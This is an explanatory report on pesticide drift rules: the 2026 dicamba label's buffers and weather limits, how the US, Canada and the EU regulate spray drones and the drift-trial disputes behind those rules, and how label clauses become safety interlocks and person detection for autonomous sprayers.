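Other restrictions support the buffer. The sprayer must produce coarse or coarser droplets, release them no more than 24 inches above the crop or target weeds, and travel no faster than 15 mph. The wind must be between 3 and 10 mph. Spraying from aircraft is banned. Spraying may start one hour after sunrise and must end two hours before sunset, to avoid the hours when temperature inversions are most common. The EPA had planned to ban spraying only during an inversion, but it kept the fixed hours after commenters pointed out that fixed hours were easier to follow and enforce.

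Every tank must also contain a drift-reduction agent, an oil emulsion that makes up 0.3 percent of the mix. At the minimum spray volume, that is about 6 fluid ounces per acre. The EPA requires the agent because most of the data behind the 240 feet came from applications that included one, so the agency had no good basis for applying the number to spraying without it.

The temperature limits deal mainly with evaporation. They depend on the highest temperature, forecast or measured, for the day of spraying and the day after:

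| Highest temperature | What the grower may spray |
|---|---|
| Below 85°F | All dicamba-tolerant crops |
| 85°F to below 95°F | At most half of the grower's dicamba-tolerant soybean and cotton acres in the county; the rest must wait until the third day after |
| 95°F or above | Nothing |

The EPA first proposed a limit of 60 percent of each field. Growers objected that they would have to treat the same field twice, and that fast-growing weeds would get too big to kill in the meantime. The final limit is easier to work with, but it doesn't cap how much dicamba is sprayed in one area on a hot day. A grower with 1,000 acres in a county may spray 500 of them that afternoon, and each of the neighbors may do the same.

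Anyone turning these restrictions into software should work from the label. EPA's announcement (2026) lists a ban on spraying within 48 hours before forecast rain, but the agency dropped this ban, according to its decision memo. The label only advises against spraying when rain is likely before the product dries, which takes at least four hours.

### Why the buffer does not contain vapor

A deposition curve describes droplets that land downwind within minutes of leaving the nozzle, so the buffer goes on the downwind side. Vapor can drift later, in whatever direction the wind is then blowing. According to Nebraska Extension (2026), dicamba can evaporate and move for up to 72 hours after spraying, though concentrations in the air are usually highest in the first eight hours. If a field is sprayed in a west wind on Monday, the buffer is on its east side, and an east wind on Tuesday can carry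 vapor across the unbuffered west edge.

The EPA argues that a droplet buffer helps because, in the field studies that Lowit and Peck describe, vapor alone caused harm over a much shorter distance than droplets and vapor together. A buffer wide enough for both should therefore protect nearby plants downwind. It doesn't protect plants on the other sides of the field, so the 2020 label required a 57-foot strip around the whole field in places with endangered species.

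Widening the buffer on every side would not solve the problem either. In its 2026 memo, the EPA expects exposure to vapor "both near the field and across wide landscape areas". A buffer calculation covers one field, but vapor over a district comes from many fields, each of which may have had the required buffer.

To reduce dicamba vapor, the 2026 label requires an approved volatility-reducing agent in every tank. The agent keeps the mixture from becoming acidic, since dicamba evaporates more readily from acidic mixtures. The EPA doubled the required amount to 40 fluid ounces per acre. The label also bans mixing in ammonium sulfate, which increases evaporation.

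The evidence for temperature limits is encouraging, but it comes from a stricter rule than the federal label's. In Minnesota, reported incidents fell by a further 95 percent when the state combined an earlier last date for spraying with an 85°F cutoff. The federal label has no last date and allows spraying on half the acreage up to 95°F. The EPA warns that weather and under-reporting may explain part of such declines.

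### The case for the approval, and the challenges to it

The EPA's case for dicamba begins with weeds such as Palmer amaranth, which can grow three inches a day. Many populations of it have become resistant to other herbicides. The agency considers dicamba's benefits high where weeds resist the alternatives but not dicamba, and low where they have become resistant to dicamba too. To address the risks, it points to what EPA's *Registration of Dicamba for Use on Dicamba-Tolerant Crops* calls "the strongest environmental protections in agency history", including a cut in the maximum annual amount from 2 pounds per acre to 1.

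Halving the annual amount of dicamba reduces the total in the environment, but it doesn't affect the buffer calculation. The limit for one application is still 0.5 pounds per acre, so the tolerable fraction for each spraying is the same.

The Center for Biological Diversity, a conservation group, objects that the spray-drift buffers are the same ones that failed under earlier approvals, and that the EPA has removed the vapor buffer meant to protect endangered species. It also doubts that anyone can enforce the temperature limit. The Environmental Protection Network argues more broadly, in *EPN Comments on Dicamba Registrations 2025* (2025), that the uncertainties about both risks and benefits are too large for the agency to weigh one against the other.

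The EPA's own record gives the critics some support. In 2020 the agency concluded that its new restrictions would eliminate exposure from both spray drift and vapor. It put the certainty of protecting ordinary plants from spray drift at 90 percent, and the certainty for vapor at more than 95 percent where all the measures applied. It then received nearly 3,500 incident reports for the 2021 season. This does not prove that the 240-foot buffer was wrong, because some applicators ignored it, left out the required additive or sprayed when a sensitive crop was downwind, and the EPA could not work out how much each cause contributed. But a calculation that assumes perfect compliance will underestimate the harm if compliance is poor. A federal appeals court made the same criticism when it threw out an earlier approval in 2020. *CBD v. EPA* (2024) recounts that the court found the label's instructions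 "difficult if not impossible" to follow.

In 2024, a federal court in Arizona threw out the next approval as well, because the EPA had not given the public the required chance to comment. This time the agency took more than 70,000 comments on its proposed decision.

Both sides went to court within three weeks of the new approval. On February 20, four farm and environmental groups asked the Ninth Circuit appeals court to cancel the approval, which could end over-the-top spraying. National Family Farm Coalition's *Petition for Review* (2026) alleges that the EPA violated both pesticide law and the Endangered Species Act, and suggests that a central question will be whether the agency complied with the 2020 ruling. Four days later, the American Soybean Association asked the Eighth Circuit to review the restrictions on spraying, which it calls arbitrary. That petition could loosen them.

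### Credit for better equipment

A fixed buffer gives a farmer no reason to buy a better sprayer. Regulators in several countries therefore shorten the buffer for equipment or surroundings that reduce drift. The EPA developed a menu of such measures for protecting endangered species, and the dicamba label uses a shortened version of it:

| Measure | Reduction | Buffer left |
|---|---|---|
| Treating 0.1 to 1 acre | 75% | 60 feet |
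| Treating more than 1 and up to 4 acres | 35% | 155 feet |
| Treating more than 4 and up to 10 acres | 15% | 205 feet |
| Basic windbreak, hedgerow or artificial screen | 50% | 120 feet |
| Advanced windbreak, hedgerow or artificial screen | 75% | 60 feet |
| Hooded sprayer, over the top of the crop | 50% | 120 feet |
| Hooded sprayer, between the rows | 75% | 60 feet |
| Nozzles that spray below the top of the crop | 50% | 120 feet |

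The applicator adds up the percentages, reduces 240 feet by the total and rounds to the nearest 5 feet. The EPA left out measures that the label already requires, such as coarse droplets, because the 240 feet accounts for them. As a result, a farmer who fits coarser nozzles than the label requires gets no reduction in the buffer.

Adding the percentages is hard to defend. A hood and a basic windbreak each allow a 50 percent reduction, so adding them eliminates the buffer. But if the hood halves the drift and the windbreak halves what remains, a quarter of the drift still gets through. In the worked example, a quarter of the drift would require a quarter of the distance, or 60 feet on the dicamba label. The ban on spraying toward sensitive plants on adjacent land would still apply, which makes the mistake less dangerous for neighboring crops, but the ban offers less protection to unlisted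 wild plants.

European schemes rate sprayers by how much they reduce drift. In the United Kingdom, sprayers earn stars for cutting drift by 25, 50, 75 or 90 percent compared with a reference sprayer. For many products, a farmer can reduce a 5-meter buffer beside water to as little as 1 meter if a better star rating, a lower dose or a wider stream allows it. The farmer must assess whether the reduction is justified and keep a record of the assessment.

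Germany and the Netherlands classify spraying equipment by the percentage by which it reduces drift, with classes including 50, 75, 90 and 95 percent. A German label can list a different distance from water for each class. The Netherlands also requires at least a 75 percent reduction for outdoor spraying, so equipment of that standard is now mandatory rather than an optional way to qualify for a narrower buffer.

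Applied to the worked example, the classes give these buffers:

| Drift reduction | Buffer |
|---|---|
| None | 190 feet |
| 50% | 94 feet |
| 75% | 46 feet |
| 90% | 18 feet |
| 95% | 9 feet |

One spot sprayer is rated in the 95 percent class. A grower with narrow fields might be able to use a product with a 9-foot buffer but not with a 190-foot one. But a rating applies only to the settings the testers used. A nozzle in the 90 percent class at low pressure may fall into a lower class at high pressure.

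### Treating only part of a field

The dicamba label allows a smaller buffer for treating less land, but only when the treated area is 10 acres or less. A spot sprayer may treat a tenth of a field or less and still not qualify. For example, a robot that sprays 20 acres of weed patches in a 200-acre field gets no reduction, even though it releases about a tenth as much herbicide as spraying the whole field. The EPA is more accommodating of such machines in its hot-weather limit. It requires Bayer's training program to cover when and how precision technology could help a grower stay within half of the acreage.

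Reducing the buffer in proportion to the area treated could leave it far too short, though the calculation would be simple. If the patches are spread evenly over a tenth of the field, the average deposit downwind also falls to about a tenth, and the 190-foot buffer in the example shrinks to 18 feet. But if the weeds are all in a 33-foot strip along the downwind edge of a square 40-acre field, the sprayer treats only 2.5 percent of the area and still needs a buffer of about 63 feet, a third of the full distance.

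A fair credit toward a smaller buffer would have to depend on where the weed patches are. A robot that detects and sprays weeds in the same pass does not have their locations when it starts. It would have to scout the field first, or start with the full buffer and treat the downwind edge last, once it has a record of where it has sprayed.

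## Deciding whether drones may spray, and within what limits

Because AgDRIFT cannot model spray drones, regulators had to decide whether drones could spray before they had deposition curves they trusted. The United States let drones follow the rules for crewed aircraft in the meantime. Canada does not allow drones to spray a product on crops until the product's label lists drone application. The European Union treats drones as aircraft, which may spray only with special permission.

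Rules on drone spraying affect more land each year. In *Supporting Spray Drones for CP Applications*, a presentation for the pesticide industry's drone task force, Bui (2026) reports that 1,710 agricultural drone operators had FAA approval in 2025, up from 40 in 2021. Drones treated 16.4 million acres in 2025, 58.7 percent more than the year before, according to a survey by the American Spray Drone Coalition, a trade group. Almost all the growth in drone spraying came from new operators, and the area each operator covered barely changed. Crewed aircraft treat nearly 127 million acres of US cropland a season, according to that industry's own association.

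### The American default

The EPA is still working on a drone policy. Seal (2025), in *Recommendations to the PERC Advisory Board for Training Materials for UAS Applicators*, quotes its interim position. A drone may apply a pesticide if it meets FAA requirements and three further conditions:

- The label does not prohibit aerial application, or limit the product to ground equipment or to one type of aircraft.
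- The application rate is consistent with the label.
- The operator follows all the other directions and precautions on the label.

On one reading of the first condition, a drone may apply a product whose label doesn't mention aircraft. The condition does rule out over-the-top dicamba, because its label bans aerial spraying. States can be stricter. In Pennsylvania, for example, a drone may apply a herbicide only if the label provides for aerial use, according to Penn State Extension's *Herbicide Applications with Drones* (2026).

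This default gives farmers the benefits of drones immediately. A drone can spray a small, awkwardly shaped field, or one too wet for a tractor, without crushing the crop. But nobody assessed drift from drones when the EPA approved the label. The National Agricultural Aviation Association's *Global Pesticide Industry Drone Task Force Submits Drone Drift Study Data* (2025) calls this a "hands-off approach". If the aerial label is too lenient for drones, the problem will first show up as drift onto neighbors' land.

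Label directions for aerial spraying also suit drones poorly. The label for the herbicide Liberty requires at least 10 gallons of spray per acre from the air, but drones frequently apply less than 4. At the required rate, a drone with a 10-gallon tank would have to land and refill after every acre, which gives its operator a reason to use less water.

Davis's *Drones* gives an Indiana state regulator's view. Operators have no drone directions to follow, so they guess, ask around or copy settings from social media. Many are new to pesticides. Davis also notes research suggesting that the effective swath (the width a drone treats properly in one pass) is roughly half the recommended one, which leaves untreated streaks. Indiana used to average fewer than 30 conventional aerial spraying businesses, but by November 2025 it had 205 businesses and 311 applicators.

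Most pesticide licensing hasn't been adapted to drones. When the association of state pesticide officials surveyed states, tribes and territories, only three of the 50 respondents reported a license category for spraying by drone. Most rely on the license for crewed aerial application, which doesn't cover everything a drone operator needs to know.

The default can also be too strict. If a label allows only ground equipment, a drone is not allowed to apply the product, even while hovering low over one patch of weeds.

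### Canada's default

In Canada, a drone may apply a pesticide only if the label specifically allows it, even if the product is already approved for ordinary aerial spraying. As of June 2025, no pesticide label allowed drone spraying on a growing crop, according to CropLife Canada's *Drone Use for Pesticide Application in Canada* (2025). The country's pesticide regulator was working with manufacturers on new labels, while companies and the government were collecting data on drift, residues and workers' exposure.

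Canada's rule protects neighbors from a drift risk that nobody has assessed, but it may also block a safer method. A farmer whose field is too wet for a tractor can hire an airplane if the label allows aerial spraying, but cannot use a drone. If spray from drones drifts less than spray from airplanes, as the pesticide industry's trials suggest, the rule pushes that farmer toward the method with more drift. The timing of any approval for drones also depends on manufacturers, who have little reason to pay for new data on a product with small sales.

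Bui describes Canadian trials that provide some of the missing evidence. They compared residues on four types of crop after drone and boom spraying at seven locations, and the initial results showed no statistically significant difference. That is reassuring for people who eat the crops, but residues in the treated field don't show how much spray drifted out of it.

### The European ban and the plan to relax it

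The EU's 2009 directive on pesticide use bans aerial spraying, though member states can grant individual exceptions. A 2022 evaluation found that handling these exceptions was the directive's largest administrative burden. The United Kingdom requires a separate pesticide approval for spray drones.

Individual permission lets an official consider the particular site, product and machine. But it takes so much time that a grower may keep using a ground sprayer even where a drone would be safer.

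In December 2025 the European Commission proposed an exemption for certain drones. Under its *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the Commission would list the drone types whose risks are no higher than those of ground equipment "for the same use". Member states could then exempt those types for professional users, but would also have to authorize each pesticide explicitly for drones, after assessing the risks of spraying it from the air.

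A drone therefore has to do as well as a ground sprayer to get on the list, which is harder than doing as well as an airplane. The result could depend on the crop. Spray from a drone would probably drift more than spray from the boom used in a wheat field, which sits close to the plants, but the drone might do better in a vineyard, where the ground equipment may be an airblast sprayer. The comparison also covers the operator's health, and the Commission expects some drones to reduce operators' exposure. The proposal doesn't explain how to weigh greater safety for the operator against more drift onto a neighbor.

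The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on the directive in May 2026. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Council agrees position to simplify and strengthen food and feed safety requirements* lists the main changes:

- The Commission would have 30 months to adopt the list, instead of the four years it had proposed.
- The European Food Safety Authority's guidance would cover the types of drone and their conditions of use, as well as the pesticides.
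- Until the list exists, member states could approve drones under the existing conditions for aerial spraying. They would have to send the Commission and the food safety authority their risk assessment within 30 days of doing so.

None of this is law yet. The directive is part of a larger package on food and pesticides, which also covers unlimited pesticide approvals. In November, Boursorama's *Pesticides : le vote sur les autorisations illimitées repoussé à 2027* (2026) reported that Parliament had postponed its vote on those approvals until 2027. The EU institutions aim to finish all such packages by the end of 2027. If the directive came into force then, the list would be due by mid-2030 on the Council's timetable, or by the end of 2031 on the Commission's.

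Drones are not holding up the package. Jochecová (2026), in *Brussels gives drones a new mission*, calls them the least controversial part of the pesticide overhaul and says member countries have wanted the change for years. But the campaign group PAN Europe argues in *EU Commission retreats from worst plan* that aerial spraying should still require individual permission because of drift. BeeLife (2026), which represents beekeepers, wants more research before the law changes, because current drones are not standardized and "remain far from risk-free". In *Food and feed safety simplification omnibus*, the EU's economic and social advisory committee (EESC) supports the change but asks for safeguards for workers and for rural residents who don't farm.

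### The task force's drift trials

The best evidence on how far drone spray travels comes from the Unmanned Aerial Pesticide Application System Task Force. Nine pesticide companies, including BASF, Bayer, Corteva and Syngenta, formed it in 2021 to produce the data regulators need. These companies stand to sell more pesticide if regulators approve drone spraying. Bui, who works for Corteva, chairs the task force's administrative committee.

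The task force ran ten trials in seven countries between February 2023 and September 2024: two each in Texas, Brazil and South Africa, and one each in Quebec, Hungary, Spain and Australia. All but the first followed Good Laboratory Practice, a quality standard for studies that companies submit to regulators.

Each trial used the same drone, a DJI T30 with hydraulic nozzles, which force liquid through a small opening as most ground sprayers do. The drone sprayed from 3 meters above bare ground. A ground sprayer then repeated the application from 0.5 meters with the same droplet category (fine, medium or coarse). Researchers used pressure gauges in the spray lines to check that the nozzles were producing the intended droplets.

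Ninety percent of the ground deposition was within 16 meters (52 feet) and 99 percent within 32 meters (105 feet). Drift varied with droplet size as expected. On average, the drone's deposits fell between the curves that US regulators use for ground sprayers and for aircraft.

The 99 percent figure leaves out spray that stayed in the air, which was most of the drift in the ground-sprayer trials Wolf describes. The task force's percentages also don't provide a buffer distance. For a product as toxic to plants as dicamba, the last 1 percent of the deposition could still cause damage.

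The finding that spray drifts more from a drone than from a ground boom is fairly secure. The drone released its spray from six times the height, and Penn State Extension reports that early research also found more drift from drones than from ground spraying. The task force has no commercial reason to exaggerate the difference. When it compared its data with six published studies of other drones and conditions, its own deposits tended to be higher.

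The finding that spray from a drone drifts less than spray from an airplane is disputed and much less secure. If it holds, the limits on aerial spraying labels already protect neighbors from drone spray, but if not, many American operators are working with limits that are too loose.

Regulators in the United States, Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom have the first set of data. Bui dates its submission to June 2024, while Davis and the National Agricultural Aviation Association give July 2025. The data from the 2024 trials followed in February 2026.

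### The crewed-aircraft industry's objections

In April 2026 the task force published a notice comparing its drone results with AgDRIFT's Tier 1 curve for aircraft. The agricultural aviation association wrote to the EPA in July to object. It represents 1,560 owners of aerial spraying businesses and 2,028 other pilots, who compete with drones for work. The association also worries that airplanes could lose a product if the EPA decides that drones make it too risky to spray from the air, because drones and airplanes share a single aerial approval.

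The National Agricultural Aviation Association's *Concerns with the comparison of drift* (2026) makes four main objections, two about the comparison with airplanes and two about whether the T30's results apply to newer drones.

The EPA had stopped using Tier 1 modeling for crewed aircraft a year before the task force's notice. According to the association's figures, the model with the EPA's new Tier 3 settings puts the deposit 200 feet downwind of an airplane at 2.9 percent of the field rate. The Tier 1 figure works out to about 4.5 percent. The change doesn't affect the drone's measured drift, but it lowers the airplane's modeled drift by about a third at that distance, so the drone's advantage shrinks or disappears.

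Tier 1 is still a reasonable comparison for existing aerial labels that the EPA approved using it, because a drone whose spray drifts less than the Tier 1 curve predicts stays within the risk the agency accepted. The objection matters more for new labels. If the EPA uses Tier 3 to justify a narrower buffer for airplanes, a drone operator following the same label can use that buffer too, although nobody calculated it for a drone.

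The drone made three or four passes in each trial. The association estimates that they covered a width of about 92 feet, based on the widest swath in the task force's preparatory tests. AgDRIFT's aerial curves assume a sprayed area 1,200 feet wide. Every extra pass adds drift, so comparing the drone's drift with those curves clearly favors the drone.

The German curve from the dicamba example gives a rough idea of the effect. By the same subtraction as before, spraying a 1,200-foot area deposits about a third more at 33 feet downwind than spraying a 92-foot strip, and 2.7 times as much at 200 feet. The curve describes ground sprayers, so the numbers for a drone would differ, but the larger area would still produce more drift. A drone that seemed to drift half as much as an airplane at 200 feet could actually drift more.

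This looks like the most serious of the four objections and the easiest to fix. The EPA could run AgDRIFT for a 92-foot area so that the areas being compared match. Measurements from a single pass would help in estimating drift from a whole field, because an analyst could add them up for as many passes as the field needs. The association points out that the task force's own protocol recommends measuring a single pass, which the trials did not do.

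Most newer drones have rotary atomizers, which are nozzles that throw liquid off a spinning disk. The operator selects a droplet size on the controller, but the atomizer may not produce it. In a 2026 test at one of the association's clinics, a DJI T50 set to coarse produced fine droplets. The clinic's equipment tends to miss the smallest droplets, so the spray was probably even finer than measured.

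Finer droplets would cause more drift than the task force measured. Changing the droplets from medium to fine in the Tier 3 model raises the deposit at 200 feet from 2.9 to 8.1 percent. But that calculation is for an airplane, and the T50 result is one example from a competitor's trade association. Some drones on the American market, such as Hylio's, still have hydraulic nozzles, so the T30 data are more relevant to them.

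The association also complains that nozzle charts ignore the air from the rotors. But it concedes that this air seems to have little effect on the size of droplets from hydraulic nozzles, so accounting for it would probably change little.

The T30 weighs up to 172 pounds at takeoff, and the T100, which reached the US market in 2026, weighs up to 386 pounds. A heavier drone must push more air down to stay up, which leaves stronger swirls of air in its wake. The association says these swirls drive spray down into the crop but also lift some of it into the air. It is hard to predict which effect would be larger, and the association knows of no published research that shows how operators can reduce drift from the wake. Until someone tests this, it seems safer to assume that heavier drones cause more drift.

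The association also mentions evaporation and fine droplets still in the air beyond 492 feet, the farthest distance at which the task force reported results. Droplets that travel that far would add to the total that leaves the field, but they wouldn't change the deposits measured closer in. The effect of evaporation depends on the weather, so hot, dry weather elsewhere could produce more drift than was recorded in the trials.

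The task force had acknowledged part of the problem in March, before the letter, when Bui listed drone models and nozzle configurations among the questions regulators might still raise. That list doesn't address the objections about Tier 1 and the sprayed width.

The association goes too far at the end of the letter when it calls it "obvious" that drones drift more than Tier 1 predicts, because it has no drone measurements over a full field to support this. Correcting for the width and allowing for finer droplets would both raise the drone's figures, but nobody has shown by how much for a modern drone. The association more usefully suggests that Brad Fritz, a US Department of Agriculture scientist, should decide what counts as a fair comparison. It says he has worked with both kinds of aircraft and that both industries respect him.

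### Why approval based on one machine ages quickly

The T30 came to the US market in 2021. The task force tested it in 2023 and 2024 and submitted the last of the data in February 2026. By then larger drones had mostly replaced it, and the T100, which weighs more than twice as much, arrived the same year. The process was not especially slow, but drones change faster than anyone can run trials on several continents and write up the results for regulators.

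The European list could have the same problem. The Commission would have 30 months under the Council's timetable, or four years under its own proposal, to decide which types of drone belong on it. The T30 went from new to outdated in about five years, so a list of named models could be full of drones that farmers no longer buy.

Regulators could instead approve any drone within limits that the evidence covers, such as a maximum weight, a release height and a tested droplet size. A new model within those limits would need no new drift trials. The association suggests that the EPA may need to set a maximum weight for this reason, and says trials should use the heaviest drone in production. The EPA's Tier 3 settings for airplanes similarly use the AT-802, the largest agricultural airplane made and used in the United States.

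A weight limit is a crude way to control spray drift, because it could exclude a heavy drone with excellent nozzles while allowing a light one that sprays a fine mist. A better solution would be a model that calculates drift from the drone's rotors, nozzles, height and speed, as AgDRIFT does for airplanes. Modelers are modernizing AGDISP, a related model, to include drones. They will still need measurements of each atomizer's droplets, because the wrong droplet size would make the predictions wrong.

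### What a drone label would have to fix

The association of state pesticide officials and CropLife America, a pesticide industry group, have organized a three-part online workshop to draft common label wording for drones. Without it, operators could face different instructions on every product. The gaps in the aerial wording suggest what the drone text should contain:

| Subject | Problem when a drone follows an aerial label | What the drone text would need |
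|---|---|---|
| Droplet size | The controller setting may not match the droplets produced | Settings that independent tests have matched to a droplet category |
| Spray volume | Drones often spray less than the minimum | A minimum based on trials at the volumes drones use |
| Release height and speed | The wording assumes an airplane, but a drone may hover or fly at up to about 30 mph | Limits that match the conditions of the drift trials |
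| Swath width | The effective swath may be half the recommended one | A tested width for each combination of drone, nozzle and height |
| Weight | The drone may be much heavier than any that researchers have tested | A maximum takeoff weight |
| Buffer | The distance comes from a model of an airplane | A distance from drone data, adjusted for the full width of a field |

Droplet size is the most urgent item because much else depends on it. Pilots of crewed agricultural aircraft can enter their nozzles and settings into US Department of Agriculture models to find their droplet size. Operators of drones with rotary atomizers have no equivalent models, so they can select "coarse" droplets in good faith and still violate the pesticide label.

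Some of these limits will conflict. Coarse droplets drift less, but a gallon of spray makes fewer of them, and a drone carries few gallons. Herbicides that kill only the parts of a weed they touch need good coverage. If the label requires coarse droplets at a very low volume, more weeds may survive and the farmer may have to spray again. For some products, drones may have to apply more water per acre and cover fewer acres an hour, which will make them less attractive.

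The aviation association wants a separate drone section on labels, at least until the EPA can model drones properly. A separate section would also protect its members, because bad results for drones would no longer threaten approval for airplanes. But if the EPA required the new text before any drone could spray, the United States would in effect adopt Canada's rule, and 1,710 operators would have to stop spraying until manufacturers updated their labels. The agency could avoid that by letting drones spray under existing aerial labels until a fixed date, with wider buffers to allow for the uncertainty.

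## Turning spray rules into limits the machine enforces

On an ordinary sprayer, the driver reads the limits on the label and decides when to close the valve. A driverless sprayer needs an interlock, a control that prevents an action, such as opening a nozzle, unless stated conditions are met. To build one, an engineer must restate each limit as something a sensor can measure or a map can store.

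The pseudocode below turns spray rules into limits for a driverless boom sprayer applying dicamba under the 2026 federal label. The last check uses a clause from section 6614 of California's regulations to show what happens when a rule requires judgment.

```
ten times a second:
    run every check
    if all pass, the nozzles may open
    if any fails, close the nozzles and log the reason

DATA
    fail if any reading is missing or more than 1 second old

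BOUNDARY
    fail if an active nozzle is closer to the edge of the
        mapped treatment area than the current position error

BUFFER
    downwind = every wind direction read in the last 10 minutes,
        plus 30 degrees on each side
    fail if the field edge is less than 240 feet away
        in any downwind direction

NEIGHBORS
    fail if the map shows sensitive plants on adjacent land
        in any downwind direction
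    fail if nobody has confirmed the map today

WIND
    fail if any reading in the last 2 minutes was
        below 3 mph or above 10 mph

INVERSION
    fail unless the time is between 1 hour after sunrise
        and 2 hours before sunset
    fail if the air 9 feet above the crop is warmer
        than the air 9 inches above it

DROPLETS
    fail if the nozzle is not an approved model
    fail if the pressure is above the limit for that nozzle
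    fail if the boom is more than 24 inches above the target

PEOPLE
    zone = 25 feet (100 feet for airblast or fine spray)
    margin = closing speed x delay
    fail if the sensors cannot cover all of the zone and margin
    fail if a person is inside them

JUDGMENT
    fail if there is a "reasonable possibility" of contaminating
        people or damaging other property
        -> no test available: ask the applicator
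```

The buffer, the zone and the wind limits come from the rules. An engineer chose the other numbers in the code, and they can matter just as much. Suppose the wind averages 8 mph with gusts to 13. A controller that tested the average would spray continuously. This one stops at the first gust and resumes only after two minutes without another, so it might hardly spray on a gusty day. The 30-degree margin is a guess about how far the wind will turn. If the wind turns that much, spray that travels 240 feet ends up about 120 feet to one side of its expected path.

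The temperature comparison requires two thermometers, one about 8 feet above the other, so the sprayer has to carry a mast or take readings from a weather station in the field. If each thermometer is accurate to half a degree, the measured difference can be off by a full degree, which is enough to hide a weak inversion.

Droplet size is easier to enforce because the controller can look it up. *Spray drift evaluation of the Ecorobotix ARA spot sprayer* found that one of the machine's nozzles produces medium droplets at pressures up to 2.5 bar, and another only up to 2.0 bar. An interlock can cap the pressure at the nozzle's limit and slow the vehicle when maintaining the dose would require more pressure. Flow rises with the square root of pressure, so above about 4.5 mph, a sprayer that delivers the right dose at 2 bar and 4 mph must either exceed 2.5 bar or apply too little.

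Several clauses still depend on facts that the machine's sensors cannot supply:

| Clause | What the controller can test | What it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| A road may count toward the buffer if nobody is on it | Whether the map shows a road | Whether someone is sitting in a parked van |
| No sensitive plants on adjacent land downwind | Crops on the map | A garden planted since the last update |
| Trained handlers may stay in the exclusion zone | Whether a person is there | Whether that person is a handler |
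| No aerial spraying near an "occupied labor camp" | Where the camp is | Whether people are living there this week |
| No "reasonable possibility" of harm | An estimated probability of harm | How high a probability is too high |
| Due care | Whether the sprayer stayed within its limits | What else a careful applicator would have done |

A cautious designer can settle some of these by assuming the worse case, such as by treating every person as an outsider and every camp as occupied. This leaves less time for spraying but breaks no rule. The same approach doesn't work for "reasonable possibility", because a machine that always assumed a reasonable possibility would never spray. Asking the applicator helps only if the applicator knows something the sensors don't report.

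### Detecting people before they reach the zone

The interlock needs time to recognize a person and close the nozzles, so it has to detect people before they enter the exclusion zone:

detection distance = zone radius + closing speed × delay

For an airblast sprayer, the radius is 100 feet, or 30.5 meters. If the sprayer is moving at 3 mph and a person jogs toward it, the gap closes at about 3.5 meters per second. With a one-second delay between detection and shutoff, the sprayer must detect the person at about 30.5 + 3.5 × 1 = 34 meters to stop spraying before they enter the radius.

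Preventing a collision takes much less sensor range. A sprayer moving at 3 mph with the same delay, braking at 1 meter per second squared, stops in about 2.2 meters. A sensor chosen to prevent collisions may therefore have far less range than the exclusion zone requires.

Some cases require detection at more than 34 meters. The zone covers public roads, and a car approaching at 50 mph raises the required distance to 54 meters. Under the rule, the zone also extends from the outermost nozzles. If those are at the tail of a 24-foot sprayer and the only lidar is at the nose, the lidar has to detect a jogger 41 meters behind it.

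Bhourji, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *MARTS*, describe a greenhouse spraying robot whose lidar has a 50-meter range and a 270-degree field of view. That range is enough for the jogger but not for the car, and the lidar doesn't cover the remaining 90 degrees. The distance at which software can tell a person from a post is also shorter than the nominal range. If a lidar takes a reading every half a degree, its beams are 30 centimeters apart at 34 meters, so a person half a meter wide reflects only one or two of them in each sweep. At 10 meters, the same person reflects five or six.

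Orchard machines can also have gaps in their sensor coverage. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) surveys orchard robots, including an autonomous tractor with a horizontal lidar on the front and blind spots under the forward sensors, at the sides and at the rear.

Foliage makes the problem far worse. Suppose tree rows stand 20 feet apart, the sprayer drives midway between two of them, and each row lets 30 percent of the laser beams through. A person 100 feet to the side is behind five rows, so about 0.2 percent of the beams aimed at them get through. At 55 feet, the distance in the Tulare County case, the person is behind three rows and 2.7 percent get through. The real shares depend on the season, the shape of the trees and the height of the sensor. A longer-range lidar would not help much, because leaves block its beams too.

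The view along the row is better. Bryson describes an autonomous John Deere orchard tractor whose lidar flags humans, pipes and other objects as the tractor drives down the row. But according to the kiwifruit survey, trees, posts, weeds or bins may partly hide a person who is about to step into the machine's path. In one experiment the survey covers, grass length affected how well a lidar detected small objects, which raises concern about detecting a child or a crouching picker. Holes are even harder to detect. According to *LiDAR-Based Negative Obstacle Detection for Unmanned Ground Vehicles in Orchards*, doubling the distance halves the angle that an upright obstacle fills but cuts a ditch's angle to a quarter.

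In a leafy orchard, the line "fail if the sensors cannot cover all of the zone and margin" would keep the nozzles shut almost all the time. Deleting it would make the machine treat unseen ground as empty. The practical alternative is to get the missing information from closed gates, cameras at the field edge, a call to the neighbor or a person on watch. The kiwifruit survey describes a project that restricted people's access while its tractors were running. A farm can do that on its own land but not in a neighboring orchard, which is where the Tulare crews were.

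Drones have the same gap. Davis notes that a rule the Federal Aviation Administration proposed in August 2025 would require drones to detect other aircraft but has no evident requirement that they detect people on the ground. In the most remote areas, the proposal would keep drones 50 feet from people not involved in the operation, half the distance set by the pesticide rule's zone.

Field error rates for the person detectors on commercial sprayers are hard to find, and accident-free hours are a poor substitute, because a machine may have met nobody. At a California advisory meeting covered by Agri-Pulse, the agricultural safety specialist John Shutske distinguished between how long a machine runs without an incident and how it avoided one. Even if a machine detects all 300 people it meets, its true miss rate could be as high as 1 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. Showing that it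 misses fewer than one person in 1,000 would take about 3,000 encounters without a miss.

### How often spot sprayers hit the right plant

Plant detection has better field data, partly because weeds don't move, so researchers can check them after spraying. Avent, Norsworthy and colleagues tested John Deere's See & Spray system in corn, cotton and soybeans in five states during 2022 (*Commercial sprayer efficiency for application success on targeted weeds*, 2025). Three of the researchers worked for the Deere subsidiary that developed the system. The team marked 7,971 weeds with stakes, mixed blue dye into the herbicide and checked each weed for dye immediately after spraying.

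See & Spray estimates the probability that each part of the image is a weed, and the operator's sensitivity setting determines how high that probability must be before a nozzle opens. The threshold was 0.4 at the highest sensitivity and 0.9 at the lowest. For weeds of median size, the estimated chances of treatment were:

| Weeds | Highest sensitivity | Lowest sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Morningglories | 99.6% | 84.4% |
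| Grasses | 99.1% | 70.3% |
| Low-growing broadleaf weeds | 99.1% | 68.8% |
| Prickly sida and velvetleaf | 98.9% | 62.9% |
| Yellow nutsedge | 98.5% | 55.8% |
| Palmer amaranth and waterhemp | 98.0% | 48.3% |

The sprayer never missed a weed more than about 25 centimeters tall and wide. The weeds it missed were small, and herbicides work best on small weeds.

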